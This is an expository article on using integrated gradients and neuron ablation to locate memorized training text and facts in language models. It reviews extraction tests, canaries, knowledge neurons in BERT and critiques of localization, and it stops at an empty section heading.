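# Integrated gradients as a method for locating memorized training text in neural networks

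## Memorized text and the neurons that may store it

Large language models sometimes reproduce passages from their training data word for word, including some that contain private contact details or copyrighted text. Researchers therefore want to know whether a memorized passage is stored in identifiable parts of the network, and whether switching those parts off stops the model from reproducing it. Integrated gradients (IG) is one method they use to look for such parts. It scores each unit in the network by its contribution to an output, and researchers then switch off the highest-scoring units.

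The results depend heavily on the kind of text. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, trained language models on short stories and had them memorize either strings of random tokens or ordinary stories repeated many times. IG was very effective at removing the random strings, but it removed less of the repeated stories and did more harm to the model's general performance. A document someone might want removed from a real model, such as a news article, is much more like a story than a random string.

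### Testing whether a model has memorized a text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it outputs a probability for every possible next token. To test for memorization, an experimenter splits a passage from the training data into a prefix and a suffix, feeds in the prefix and checks whether the model produces the suffix. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) defines a string *s* as extractable with *k* tokens of context if some *k*-token string *p* comes directly before *s* in the training data, and the model outputs *s* when prompted with *p* under greedy decoding, which means taking the most probable token at every step. The paper's example is a training text containing "My phone number is 555-6789". The number is extractable if the model outputs it when prompted with "My phone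 number is".

A memorized sequence is a training text that a model reproduces word for word, or nearly so, when given its beginning. In *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023) gave models the first 32 tokens of a passage and compared their output with the next 48, which is roughly 160 characters. They counted a passage as memorized if the model predicted at least 90% of those 48 tokens correctly when given the true text up to each point, and if its own unaided continuation differed from the original by no more than 20 characters. For example, a model from the Pythia family (open models with public training data) reproduced all 48 tokens without an error for the welcome text of a Pokémon fan site, which asks visitors to create an account.

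Some suffixes are so predictable that a model can complete them without having seen them. To measure how often this happens, Carlini and colleagues gave the same prompts to GPT-2, which had trained on different data. GPT-2 completed about 6% of them, mostly number sequences, repetitions and stock phrases. A model of similar size that had trained on the passages completed 40%. Chang and colleagues therefore excluded any suffix with fewer than 16 distinct tokens.

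The length of the prefix also matters. In the 2022 experiments, a model with 6 billion parameters completed 33% of the test sequences from 50 tokens of context and 65% from 450, on a sample that deliberately favoured duplicated text. Repetition in the training data also raised the rate. A failed test at one prefix length is therefore weak evidence that the text is absent. Exact matching can also miss a suffix that has a high probability, because greedy decoding may choose a different token at one position. Satvaty, Sharafi and colleagues (2026) therefore scored the probability of the suffix directly in *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* They counted a 32-token suffix as exposed when its total log-probability was above −16, equivalent to a geometric mean probability above about 61% per token.

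Most of the experiments on neurons use a graded measure of this sort, the loss. For each token of the suffix, one takes the probability that the model gave to the correct token, takes the negative logarithm, and averages over the suffix:

$$\ell = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(s_t \mid p, s_{<t})$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens in the suffix and $s_{<t}$ is the part of the suffix before token $t$. A correct token adds nothing to the sum if the model gave it probability 1, about 0.69 if the probability was one half, and about 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, which equals the number of equally likely tokens that would give the same average loss. The largest Pythia model that Chang and colleagues used had a perplexity of about 15 on random samples of its training corpus, whereas perplexity approaches 1 on a perfectly memorized sequence.

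*SoK* (Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis, 2023) defines memorization by influence rather than recitation. Under this definition, proposed by the computer scientist Vitaly Feldman, memorization is the influence of a training example on the model's own prediction of it. To measure it, one compares the model's expected performance on the example after training with it and after training without it. This is impractical for large language models because it can take hundreds or thousands of training runs. It also gives a different answer from the prefix-and-suffix test for repeated text. If the data contain a hundred copies of a poem and the model recites it perfectly, the prefix-and-suffix test detects the memorization, but the influence of any single copy is close to zero because the model can still learn the poem from the other ninety-nine.

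### Canaries and repeated natural text

A model can have a low loss on text it hasn't memorized, because some text is easy to predict. Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *The Secret Sharer* that any decent model of English should find "Mary had a little lamb" more likely than "correct horse battery staple", even if only the second phrase was in its training data. They therefore used canaries, which are artificial sequences that the experimenter plants in the training data to test whether the model memorizes them.

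In one experiment, researchers filled the template "The random number is ..." with nine random digits, added the sentence to a small corpus of financial news and trained a model on it. The model assigned the planted sentence, with 281265017, a higher probability than the same sentence with any other nine digits. Its log-perplexity, which in that study is a sum of base-2 logarithms over the whole sequence instead of an average, was 14.63 bits. The runner-up differed by a single digit and had a log-perplexity of 18.56 bits, which makes it about 15 times less likely. A model that had never seen the number would assign the digits alone about 30 bits. General knowledge of English does not help predict random digits, so memorization is the only plausible explanation for the gap. The same study found that models memorize such sequences early in training, long before the loss on unseen text stops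 falling. Memorization therefore differs from overfitting, as Usynin and colleagues also insist.

Canaries remain a standard tool, but their design affects the results. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) fine-tuned models on records containing made-up secret codes. When the input showed the code during training, models could copy it from the prompt but failed to recall it once it was removed, even after many repetitions. If the input instead hid the code, models could learn to recall it reliably. Adding other canaries to the training set could also raise a canary's measured memorization, even when that canary was repeated no more often. The researchers advise auditors to check that their conclusions hold under such changes before applying them to other training records.

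Repeated natural text occurs many times in training but otherwise resembles the rest of the data. Examples include licence terms, famous poems and the stories in the experiment by Ghosal and colleagues. A model can predict much of a story from its general knowledge of the language, and has to memorize only the details specific to that story, such as a name or a turn in the plot. The neurons used to reproduce the story may therefore include some that the model needs for all its other text. This overlap is likely to be smaller for a random string. Ghosal and colleagues suspect that the overlap is why IG did worse on stories, and they caution that canaries may be less representative than repeated natural text of the documents that large language models memorize.

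### The feed-forward block as a memory

Most searches for memorized text look in the feed-forward blocks. A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, is a stack of layers, and each layer contains an attention block, which moves information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward block, which processes each position separately. The feed-forward block takes a vector $x$ and computes

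$$h = \sigma(Wx), \qquad o = Vh = \sum_i h_i v_i$$

where $W$ and $V$ are matrices of learned weights, $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function and $v_i$ is the $i$-th column of $V$. Each coordinate of $h$ is a neuron, and the number $h_i$ is its activation. The output is a sum in which each neuron contributes its own fixed vector $v_i$, scaled by its activation. With three neurons and activations of 0.2, 0 and 1.5, the output is $0.2v_1 + 1.5v_3$. Real blocks are much larger: the Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters has 32 layers of 16,384 neurons, a little over half a million in all.

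The formula can be read as a lookup memory. Row $i$ of $W$ acts as a key, since it determines which inputs activate neuron $i$, and $v_i$ is the value that the neuron adds to the output. According to *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022), the designers of the transformer pointed out this reading in 2017. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) tested it on a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles. They sampled 160 keys, retrieved the 25 training prefixes that activated each key most strongly, and asked human annotators to look for patterns. The annotators found at least one pattern for every key. For example, a key in the first layer responded to text ending in "substitutes", and one in the last layer responded to passages about television shows.

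In the upper layers, the value vectors carried information about the next token. The token that a value vector most favoured matched the one that followed its key's strongest trigger in up to 3.5% of cases, compared with 0.0004% for a random guess. In the lower ten layers, the match rate was close to zero. Researchers came to treat feed-forward blocks as the place where a model stores what it has learned, largely because of this evidence and because these blocks hold about two-thirds of a transformer's parameters.

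A layer's prediction usually combines the contributions of many neurons, so a search for the neurons behind a memorized sequence has to look for a set of them rather than one. In the same model, a typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 neurons in a layer. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's top prediction differed from the top prediction of every neuron in it.

Newer models often use gated blocks, in which each activation is the product of two quantities computed from the input. The output is still a weighted sum of value vectors. In *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) found that the neurons in models including Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 were about as easy to interpret as the features of sparse autoencoders. Sparse autoencoders are separate networks that researchers train to break activations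 down into simpler parts.

### Switching neurons off

Because the output is a sum, switching off a neuron by setting $h_i$ to zero removes only its term, changing the output from $o$ to $o - h_i v_i$. In the example with three neurons, zeroing the third leaves $0.2v_1$. This operation is called ablation, though some papers call it dropout or knockout. It happens at test time and requires no retraining. For example, *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) sets the activations of the neurons it detected to zero at every token position except the first, and leaves all other neurons unchanged.

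The subtraction is exact only within the block. It also changes the input to later layers, which changes their activations, so the final effect on the model's prediction can be larger or smaller than the missing term's direct effect.

Chang and colleagues chose ablation over retraining the selected weights because retraining has enough freedom to suppress a text even when the researcher has picked the wrong neurons. Setting neurons to zero allows much less freedom, so if the text disappears, the chosen neurons must have mattered. They may still have mattered for something general. For example, the embeddings that turn tokens into vectors are necessary for reciting the Declaration of Independence, but they don't store it. Experiments therefore need to measure the effect on other text as well. Ghosal and colleagues call the rise in loss on the memorized sequences *sequence forgetting* and the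 rise in loss on held-out text *model degradation*. Successful localization, meaning identifying the components responsible for reciting a given sequence, should produce a lot of forgetting with little degradation.

### Neurons, training examples and input words

*Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) sorts attribution methods by what they score. For example, GPT2-XL, an older OpenAI model, can recite the sentence of the Declaration of Independence that begins "We hold these truths". Component attribution scores neurons or other internal parts of the model by how much they contribute to the recitation. Data attribution scores the many training documents that contain the sentence by how much each one taught it to the model. Feature attribution scores each word of the prompt by how much it contributed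 to the word that came next.

Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. Ablating a set of neurons may stop the recitation without indicating which web page the text came from. The standard of proof also differs. Ablating neurons requires no training, but for training data, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) explain in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* that the gold standard is to remove an example from the training set, retrain the model and see what changes. They could do this only as a check on a small model, removing between 20 and 100 text segments at a time.

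IG began as a feature-attribution method, and Zhang and colleagues still list it as one. In that form, it scores pixels or words by accumulating gradients along a path from a baseline input to the actual input. To score neurons, researchers instead use a path of activations $h_i$, from zero to their values when the model generates the memorized text.

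## How integrated gradients scores neurons for one sequence

The gradient of a network's output with respect to one of its inputs is the rate at which the output changes when that input changes slightly. Multiplying the gradient by the input's value gives a quick estimate of how much the input contributed, and for a purely linear model the estimate is exact. In a neural network it can be badly wrong, because the output may have levelled off before the input reached its actual value. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of

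$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$$

where ReLU is a function that turns negative numbers into zero. The output rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and stays at 1 from there on. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so the quick estimate gives $x$ no credit, even though the output would be 0 if $x$ were 0.

Memorized text is an extreme case of this. A language model computes a raw score (a logit) for each token and converts the logits into probabilities. The derivative of a token's probability $P$ with respect to its own logit is $P(1-P)$, which is 0.25 when $P$ is 0.5 but about 0.001 when $P$ is 0.999. A model that has memorized a sequence perfectly therefore has tiny gradients at its actual activations, even for neurons that are essential for reproducing the sequence.

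### The original method

IG avoids this problem by collecting gradients along a whole path to the input instead of only at the end. The path starts from a baseline $x'$, an input that stands for the absence of information, and runs in a straight line to the actual input $x$. For images the baseline is usually a black image, and for text it can be a vector of zeros in place of each word's embedding. A number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 marks the position on the path. At $\alpha = 0.5$, for example, the path from a black image has reached the same picture at half brightness. The score of the $i$-th input is

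$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

where $F$ is the function that the network computes. The integral is the average gradient along the path, and the factor in front is the distance that the input travels. In the example above, with a baseline of 0 and $x = 2$, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. The average is 0.5 and the distance is 2, so the score is 1, which matches the change in the output.

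Sundararajan and colleagues defended the method with axioms, properties they thought any attribution method should have. They distrusted tests that alter the highest-scoring pixels and measure the drop in the prediction, since the prediction may drop simply because the altered image is unlike any in the training data. Ablating neurons raises the same doubt, because it can put a network into a state it never reached in training.

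The axiom of *sensitivity* requires that if the input and the baseline differ in only one feature and give different outputs, that feature has a nonzero score. The plain gradient violates this axiom in the example at $x = 2$. A companion axiom requires a score of zero for any feature that the function does not depend on.

*Implementation invariance* requires a method to give the same scores for any two networks that compute the same function, however differently they are built. The paper's example is a pair of small networks:

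$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big) \quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

The two networks give the same output for every input. At $x_1 = 3$, $x_2 = 1$ both output 1, and with a baseline of zero IG gives $x_1$ a score of 1.5 and $x_2$ a score of −0.5 in both networks. The negative score means $x_2$ lowered the output. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, two earlier methods that pass credit backwards through the network layer by layer, give the inputs scores that differ between the two networks.

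*Completeness* requires the scores to add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, the output at the actual input minus the output at the baseline. By the chain rule, $F$ changes at the rate $\sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\,\partial F/\partial x_i$ as $\alpha$ increases. Integrating that rate from 0 to 1 gives the total change in $F$, and each term of the sum integrates to one IG score, so IG satisfies *completeness*. *Completeness* also implies *sensitivity*, since if only one feature differs from the baseline, its score must equal the whole change. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) describes the advantage of *completeness* as a complete accounting, in which each score is a portion of the change in $F$.

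These axioms also allow curved paths. Any smooth path from the baseline to the input gives scores with the same total, but different paths can divide that total differently. Sundararajan and colleagues proved that the straight line is the only single path that always preserves symmetry, meaning that two inputs receive equal scores if swapping them never changes the function and they have equal values in both the baseline and the actual input.

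The choice is still partly a convention. For the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), IG gives all the credit to $x_1$, because the smaller input determines the output all along the path. The Shapley–Shubik method, which switches the inputs on one at a time and averages over every order, gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues thought it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one of these answers. Later researchers found other sets of axioms that lead to the same straight-line formula. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) counts this in the method's favour but cautions that each proof fixes the class of methods and the path in advance.

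### From inputs to neurons

The variables in the formula don't have to be the network's inputs. A researcher can cut the network at a hidden layer, treat everything after the cut as the function $F$, and treat the layer's activations as its inputs. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, applied IG to neurons in this way to look for facts in BERT, a transformer that fills in missing words. Chang and colleagues then applied it to memorized sequences. In their version, $z$ is the vector of activations in one feed-forward layer, and $P(z)$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct next token when the layer has those activations. The baseline is zero activation, so the score of neuron $i$ is

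$$\mathrm{IG}_i(z) = z_i\int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha z)}{\partial z_i}\,d\alpha$$

At $\alpha = 0$ all the neurons in the layer are off, and at $\alpha = 1$ the model runs normally. In between, every neuron in the layer has the same fraction of its usual activation.

*Completeness* now means that the scores of all the neurons in the layer add up to $P(z) - P(0)$. Suppose a model gives the next word of a memorized poem a probability of 0.98, which falls to 0.38 when all the neurons in one layer are off. The scores in that layer then add up to 0.60. Switching off all the neurons in another layer might lower the probability only to 0.97, perhaps because other layers supply the same information. The scores there would add up to 0.01, although individual neurons may have larger positive and negative scores that cancel out.

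The calculation so far covers a single token. To score neurons for a whole suffix, Chang and colleagues repeat it for each of the suffix's $T$ tokens, always giving the model the true text up to that point, and take the average:

$$A(i) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{IG}_i(h_t)$$

Here $h_t$ is the layer's activation vector at the position where the model predicts token $t$. Averaging hides how a neuron's contribution varies from token to token. In a suffix of 48 tokens, a neuron that adds 0.48 to the probability of one token and nothing to the rest has the same score, 0.01, as a neuron that adds 0.01 to the probability of every token. The method changes activations only at the position where the model makes the prediction, so the score also leaves out indirect effects that start at earlier positions and reach the prediction through attention.

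The axioms guarantee less for neurons than for inputs. *Implementation invariance* covers only the part of the network after the cut, and two models with identical behaviour can split a computation differently among their neurons. For example, replacing a neuron that has a score of 0.6 with two copies, each with half the original value vector, would leave the model's output unchanged, but each copy would have a score of 0.3 and might fall below the cutoff for ablation. Scaling up a neuron's activations and scaling down its value vector by the same factor would not change its IG score, but would move the neuron up in a ranking by raw activation.

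### The procedure and its numerical error

A computer can't evaluate the gradient at every point on the path, so in practice researchers replace the integral with a sum over $m$ evenly spaced points:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(z) \approx \frac{z_i}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\partial P\!\left(\tfrac{k}{m}z\right)}{\partial z_i}$$

With 20 points, the full procedure for one memorized sequence is as follows:

1. Run the model on the prefix and any earlier suffix tokens, and record the activations of one feed-forward layer at the last position.
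2. Multiply the whole activation vector by 1/20, 2/20 and so on up to 20/20. For each scaled vector, run the rest of the model and compute the gradient of the correct token's probability with respect to every neuron in the layer.
3. For each neuron, average the 20 gradients and multiply the result by the neuron's actual activation.
4. Repeat these steps for every token in the suffix and average the scores.
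5. Do the same for every other layer.
6. Rank the neurons within each layer by score, then ablate the top *k* percent.

One backward pass gives the gradients for all the neurons in a layer. For the 32 layers of the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, IG takes 640 gradient computations per token. Ablating the neurons one at a time would take more than half a million runs of the model, and IG is much faster in practice.

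Chang and colleagues rank neurons within each layer and select the same number from every layer. In this Pythia model, the top 0.1% is about 16 neurons per layer. This method can select neurons in a layer that contributes almost nothing to the sequence. Dai and colleagues instead kept every neuron whose score was above 20% of the highest score for the prompt. With this rule, the selected neurons can cluster in a few layers, but a single very high score can raise the threshold enough to exclude most other neurons.

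The number of points affects the accuracy. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the sum within 5% of the integral, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation system because it was highly nonlinear. They recommended comparing the total score with the actual change in output and using more points if the two disagreed. Dai and colleagues used 20 points, and Chang and colleagues used 20 intervals. Captum, a general-purpose attribution library, uses 50 points by default and places them by Gauss–Legendre quadrature, which chooses unevenly spaced points and weights to reduce the error.

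Twenty evenly spaced points can be too few if the probability rises steeply. If it climbs from near 0 to near 1 within less than a twentieth of the path, the points can all fall where the curve is almost flat, and the sum will miss most of the rise. This error affects the ranking of neurons only if it is proportionally larger for some neurons than for others.

### Two redundant neurons

A small example shows how IG differs from the plain gradient and from ablating one neuron at a time. Suppose the output depends on two neurons through

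$$F(h_1, h_2) = h_1 + h_2 - h_1h_2$$

and both activations are 1. The output is then 1. If either neuron is off, the output is still 1, and if both are off, it is 0. The neurons are redundant, like two copies of the same phone number.

The gradient with respect to $h_1$ is $1 - h_2$, which is 0 at the actual activations. Ablating the first neuron alone also leaves the output unchanged. By symmetry, the same is true of the second neuron. Both measures therefore make the two neurons look irrelevant, even though the output depends entirely on them.

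IG scales the neurons together, so both activations equal $\alpha$ along the path. The gradient with respect to $h_1$ is then $1 - \alpha$, and the score is

$$\mathrm{IG}_1 = 1 \times \int_0^1 (1 - \alpha)\,d\alpha = 0.5$$

The second neuron also scores 0.5, and the two scores add up to 1, the full change in the output.

With 20 points, the sum above gives each neuron 0.475 instead of 0.5, because the gradient falls steadily along the path and the sum takes it at the far end of each interval. Taking it at the near end gives 0.525. The total is 0.95 or 1.05 instead of 1, an error of 5%. With 50 evenly spaced points at the far ends, each score would be 0.49. Gauss–Legendre quadrature would give exactly 0.5, because it is exact when the gradient changes linearly.

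Ablating a neuron with a score of 0.5 does not necessarily lower the output by 0.5. In this example, ablating one neuron does nothing, and ablating both removes the entire output. If instead $F = h_1h_2$, ablating either neuron reduces the output from 1 to 0. IG still gives each neuron 0.5, because the gradient along the path is $\alpha$, which also averages one half. The following table compares these two cases with a third in which the neurons' contributions add, with all activations equal to 1.

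| Output | Gradient × activation, each neuron | Effect of ablating one neuron | IG, each neuron | Effect of ablating both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $h_1 + h_2 - h_1h_2$ (either is enough) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| $h_1h_2$ (both are necessary) | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| $(h_1 + h_2)/2$ (contributions add up) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

IG finds the relevant neurons in all three cases, but the scores do not show which case applies. This matters when choosing *k*, because if a model stores a passage redundantly, ablating too few neurons may leave the passage intact even when the ranking is correct.

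### Scaling one neuron or the whole layer

The advantage of IG in the redundant case depends on scaling the neurons together. Suppose one scales only the first neuron and keeps the second at its actual value of 1. The gradient with respect to $h_1$ is then $1 - 1 = 0$ all along the path, and the score is 0. This follows from a general rule. When only neuron $i$ moves, the integral adds up the changes in $P$ along a path in one dimension, so by the fundamental theorem of calculus

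$$z_i\int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(z_1, \dots, \alpha z_i, \dots, z_n)}{\partial z_i}\,d\alpha = P(z) - P(z \text{ with } z_i = 0)$$

The right-hand side is the drop in probability from ablating that neuron alone. IG on a single neuron therefore computes the same quantity as ablating it, but more slowly, since ablation needs only one extra run of the model. Scaling the whole layer instead divides the joint effect of all the neurons among them.

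The published descriptions differ on whether to scale one neuron or the whole layer. The equation in Dai and colleagues varies one neuron, which their text describes as changing gradually from 0 to its original value. Taken literally, their scores are single-neuron ablation effects. Chang and colleagues scale the whole vector, and they cite Dai and colleagues for using a zero vector as the baseline. They say they closely followed the code in *knowledge neurons*, an open-source replication of the BERT study by EleutherAI, the research group that released the Pythia models. The replication's documentation specifies 20 steps and an average over the answer's tokens, as in Chang and colleagues, but does not specify whether the code scales one neuron or the whole layer.

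The reported running times suggest that both earlier implementations scaled whole layers. The BERT model in the original study has 12 layers of 3,072 neurons, or 36,864 in all. Dai and colleagues took 13.3 seconds on average to find the neurons for a fact with nine prompts. At 20 steps per prompt, scoring each neuron separately would have required about 6.6 million gradient computations in that time, far more than their graphics processors could manage. Scaling whole layers would have required 2,160. EleutherAI estimates that its code needs about a day on one good graphics processor to cover the dataset, which had more than 250,000 prompts in the original study. That is also too little time to score each neuron separately. It is therefore reasonable to read the IG results of all three projects as shares of a joint effect, despite the notation in the BERT paper.

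### Conductance

A related method, conductance, also extends IG to hidden neurons but uses a different path. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, define the conductance of a neuron as the part of the inputs' IG scores that flows through it. They move the network's input in a straight line from a baseline input to the actual one, and let the hidden activations change as a result. For a neuron with activation $y$, the total conductance is

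$$\mathrm{Cond}^y(x) = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial y}\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial y}\,\frac{dy}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha$$

The second form follows from the chain rule, because summing the effects of all the inputs on $y$ gives the rate at which $y$ changes along the path. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018) showed in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* that conductance is equivalent to IG along a path in the hidden layer. This let them compute conductance with standard gradient operations, whereas the original implementation needed several custom ones and scaled poorly.

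The memorization studies start each neuron at zero and increase it in a straight line. With conductance, a neuron starts at whatever activation the baseline input produces, and it may rise and fall before reaching its final value. Conductances in a layer add up to the effect of replacing the baseline input with the actual one, provided that all the information passes through that layer. In a transformer, information can bypass a feed-forward block, so the block's neurons would account for only part of that effect. Scaling the neurons directly instead measures how much the block itself adds to the probability of the next token, which is closer to what an experimenter wants to know before ablating its neurons.

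Dhamdhere and colleagues also ran an early test of ranking units by such a score and ablating them. They used an image classifier with 5,484 filters, which are groups of neurons that detect the same pattern in different parts of an image. For each of 100 images, they ablated the filters in order of conductance until the predicted label changed. This took 3.7 filters on average and never more than 16. They also ranked the filters by internal influence, a score that averages the gradient along the path but ignores how far the neuron's activation moves. Ablating the top ten filters in that ranking changed the label for only 5 of the 100 images.

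They also ablated individual filters and correlated the drop in the label's raw score with each measure of importance. The correlation was 0.92 for gradient times activation, 0.79 for conductance and 0.07 for raw activation. The researchers cautioned that this test favours gradient times activation, because ablating one filter at a time is much like computing a gradient in one large step. As the redundant pair shows, single-filter ablation and gradient times activation can miss the same neurons, so a high correlation between them is weak evidence that either is right.

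In a second network, which classified the sentiment of written reviews, relatively many filters influenced every prediction. Dhamdhere and colleagues concluded that this network's behaviour was redundant.

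## Knowledge neurons for facts in BERT

Dai and colleagues (2021) looked for the neurons in BERT that supply the missing word in a sentence such as "The capital of Ireland is ___". They called these *knowledge neurons*, on the hypothesis that feed-forward blocks store facts as well as simpler patterns. As an important check, they also prompted BERT for the same fact in different words, a step that later studies of memorized text had to leave out.

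### Prompts and paraphrases

The facts came from ParaRel, a dataset in which experts wrote several sentence templates for each relation, such as "capital" or "place of birth". Dai and colleagues used 34 relations, with an average of almost nine templates each, covering 27,738 facts with single-word answers.

For each prompt, they scored the neurons at the position of the blank and kept those above 20% of the highest score. This selection can include neurons that help with the prompt's grammar or vocabulary. To remove these, they compared the selections for all the prompts about the same fact and kept only the neurons that appeared in more than about 70% of them. For example, ParaRel expresses membership as "is a member of", "belongs to the organization of" and "is affiliated with". A neuron that supplies the organization's name should score highly with every wording, while one that responds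 to the phrase "is a member of" should not.

The filter removes only what differs between the prompts. Every prompt about Ireland's capital contains "Ireland" and has "Dublin" as its answer, so a neuron that favours city names in general could pass. The researchers also moved the 70% cutoff up or down in steps of five points until the average for a relation was between two and five neurons. Their final average of 4.13 neurons per fact partly reflects that target range, so it is not evidence that BERT stores a fact in about four neurons.

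This filter cannot be used on a verbatim passage, because the model has memorized the exact wording and may stop reciting if an experimenter rephrases the prefix. Prefixes of different lengths would be the closest substitute for paraphrases, but they share the same wording.

### Ablation and amplification

For comparison, Dai and colleagues repeated the procedure using each neuron's raw activation instead of its IG score. They then set the selected neurons to zero or doubled their activations, and measured the relative change in the probability of the correct answer.

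| | IG | Raw activation |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons per fact | 4.13 | 3.96 |
| Neurons shared by two facts with the same relation | 1.23 | 2.85 |
| Neurons shared by two facts with different relations | 0.09 | 1.92 |
| Change in probability after ablation | −29.03% | −1.47% |
| Change in probability after doubling | +31.17% | −1.27% |

Raw activation mostly picked neurons that are active on all sorts of prompts, and ablating them had almost no effect. The IG neurons were more specific, and ablating them had a much larger effect, which is considerable given that there were only about four of them out of 36,864. Still, a 29% fall would lower a probability of 0.90 only to 0.64, so the correct answer would remain the most likely one.

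The researchers also collected about 210,000 web passages that contained both the subject and the answer of a fact, and hid the answer. The fact's knowledge neurons had an average activation of 0.485 on these passages, compared with 0.019 on passages that contained only the subject and −0.018 on random text. Part of the gap may arise because the passages with only the subject had a random word hidden instead of a name. Individual examples are more informative. The neurons for Ireland's capital had an average activation of 5.77 on a sentence that called Dublin the capital and largest city of Ireland, but only 1.27 on one that praised it as a destination. Both sentences contain both names, so the names alone do not explain the difference.

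### Rewriting and erasing facts

Dai and colleagues also tried to change facts by editing the value vectors of the selected neurons. To replace an answer whose word embedding is $t$ with one whose embedding is $t'$, they changed each neuron's value vector as follows:

$$v_i \leftarrow v_i - t + 8t'$$

Editing the knowledge neurons changed BERT's answer in 48.5% of cases and made the intended answer its top prediction in 34.4%. The same edit to random neurons changed 4.7% of answers and never produced the intended one.

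To erase a whole relation, they set the value vectors of its 20 most common knowledge neurons to zero. Perplexity on places of birth rose from 1,450 to 2,996, while perplexity on other relations rose by 1.1%. BERT was already very unsure of the answers at a perplexity of 1,450, so there was little knowledge to erase. Of the four relations they tested, BERT was best at country of citizenship, where perplexity rose only from 28.0 to 38.3.

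### Why a successful edit proves little about location

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, found that editing a fact can succeed far from where a localization method places it. They used Causal Tracing to locate facts in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. This method adds noise to the subject of a prompt so that the model loses the answer, then restores the original internal values a few layers at a time to see which ones bring the answer back. For 652 facts, they compared the tracing result at a layer with the success of editing that layer with ROME, which rewrites a feed-forward weight matrix to make the model give a new answer.

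At layer 6, the usual layer for such edits, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result raised this only to 94.8%. ROME worked almost equally well at every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last. They suggest that an edit in one layer can override information the model has accumulated in others.

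They did not test IG, but they list Dai and colleagues among the researchers who used edits to validate a localization. The concern clearly applies to the update experiment. Adding $8t'$ to the value vector of any active neuron pushes the output towards the new answer, whether or not that neuron helped produce the old one. Random neurons are a weak control because many are inactive on a given prompt. A better control would be neurons that are equally active but have low IG scores. The concern applies less to ablation because it inserts no new answer.

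Comparing localization methods with each other also cannot show whether they find where a model stores knowledge, because it measures only whether the methods agree. *LACUNA* (2026), a testbed for methods that remove knowledge from models, therefore sets where the model will store the knowledge before training the model on it.

### Neurons for grammar

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied the same IG search to grammar in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* They used pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "Carl cures those horses" and the ungrammatical "Carl cures that horses". In BERT, the search found one neuron for singular "this" and "that" and another for plural "these" and "those". It found the plural neuron for every combination of a plural determiner and a noun. The grammar neurons were in the same upper layers as the neurons for facts,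 and the search localized them about as precisely.

Ablating the plural neuron also made BERT less likely to predict "two", "several" and other plural words that had not been used to find the neuron. The same was true of "scattered", which can describe a singular noun ("scattered rioting") but occurs more often with plural ones. Niu and colleagues concluded that the neurons reflect how often words occur together, rather than grammatical rules or knowledge.

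They also found that ablating the neurons rarely changed the model's choice. Ablation reduced the share of correct choices between singular and plural from 100% to 94.8%, the largest drop in the four sets of sentences they reported. For facts, they cited another group's tests, in which knowledge-neuron edits produced the intended answer in 1.66% to 47.86% of cases, depending on the model and dataset.

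Niu and colleagues also report that, after a ROME edit, GPT-2 XL recommended seeing a lawyer for a toothache but still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain". The edit changed the response to a particular word but not the underlying belief, if there was one. They therefore prefer to say that feed-forward blocks store "token expression patterns".

This objection is a strong argument against calling the neurons a store of knowledge, but a weaker one against using IG to find neurons that influence a given word, since ablating the plural neuron had a consistent effect on plural words.

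### Different neurons for different wordings

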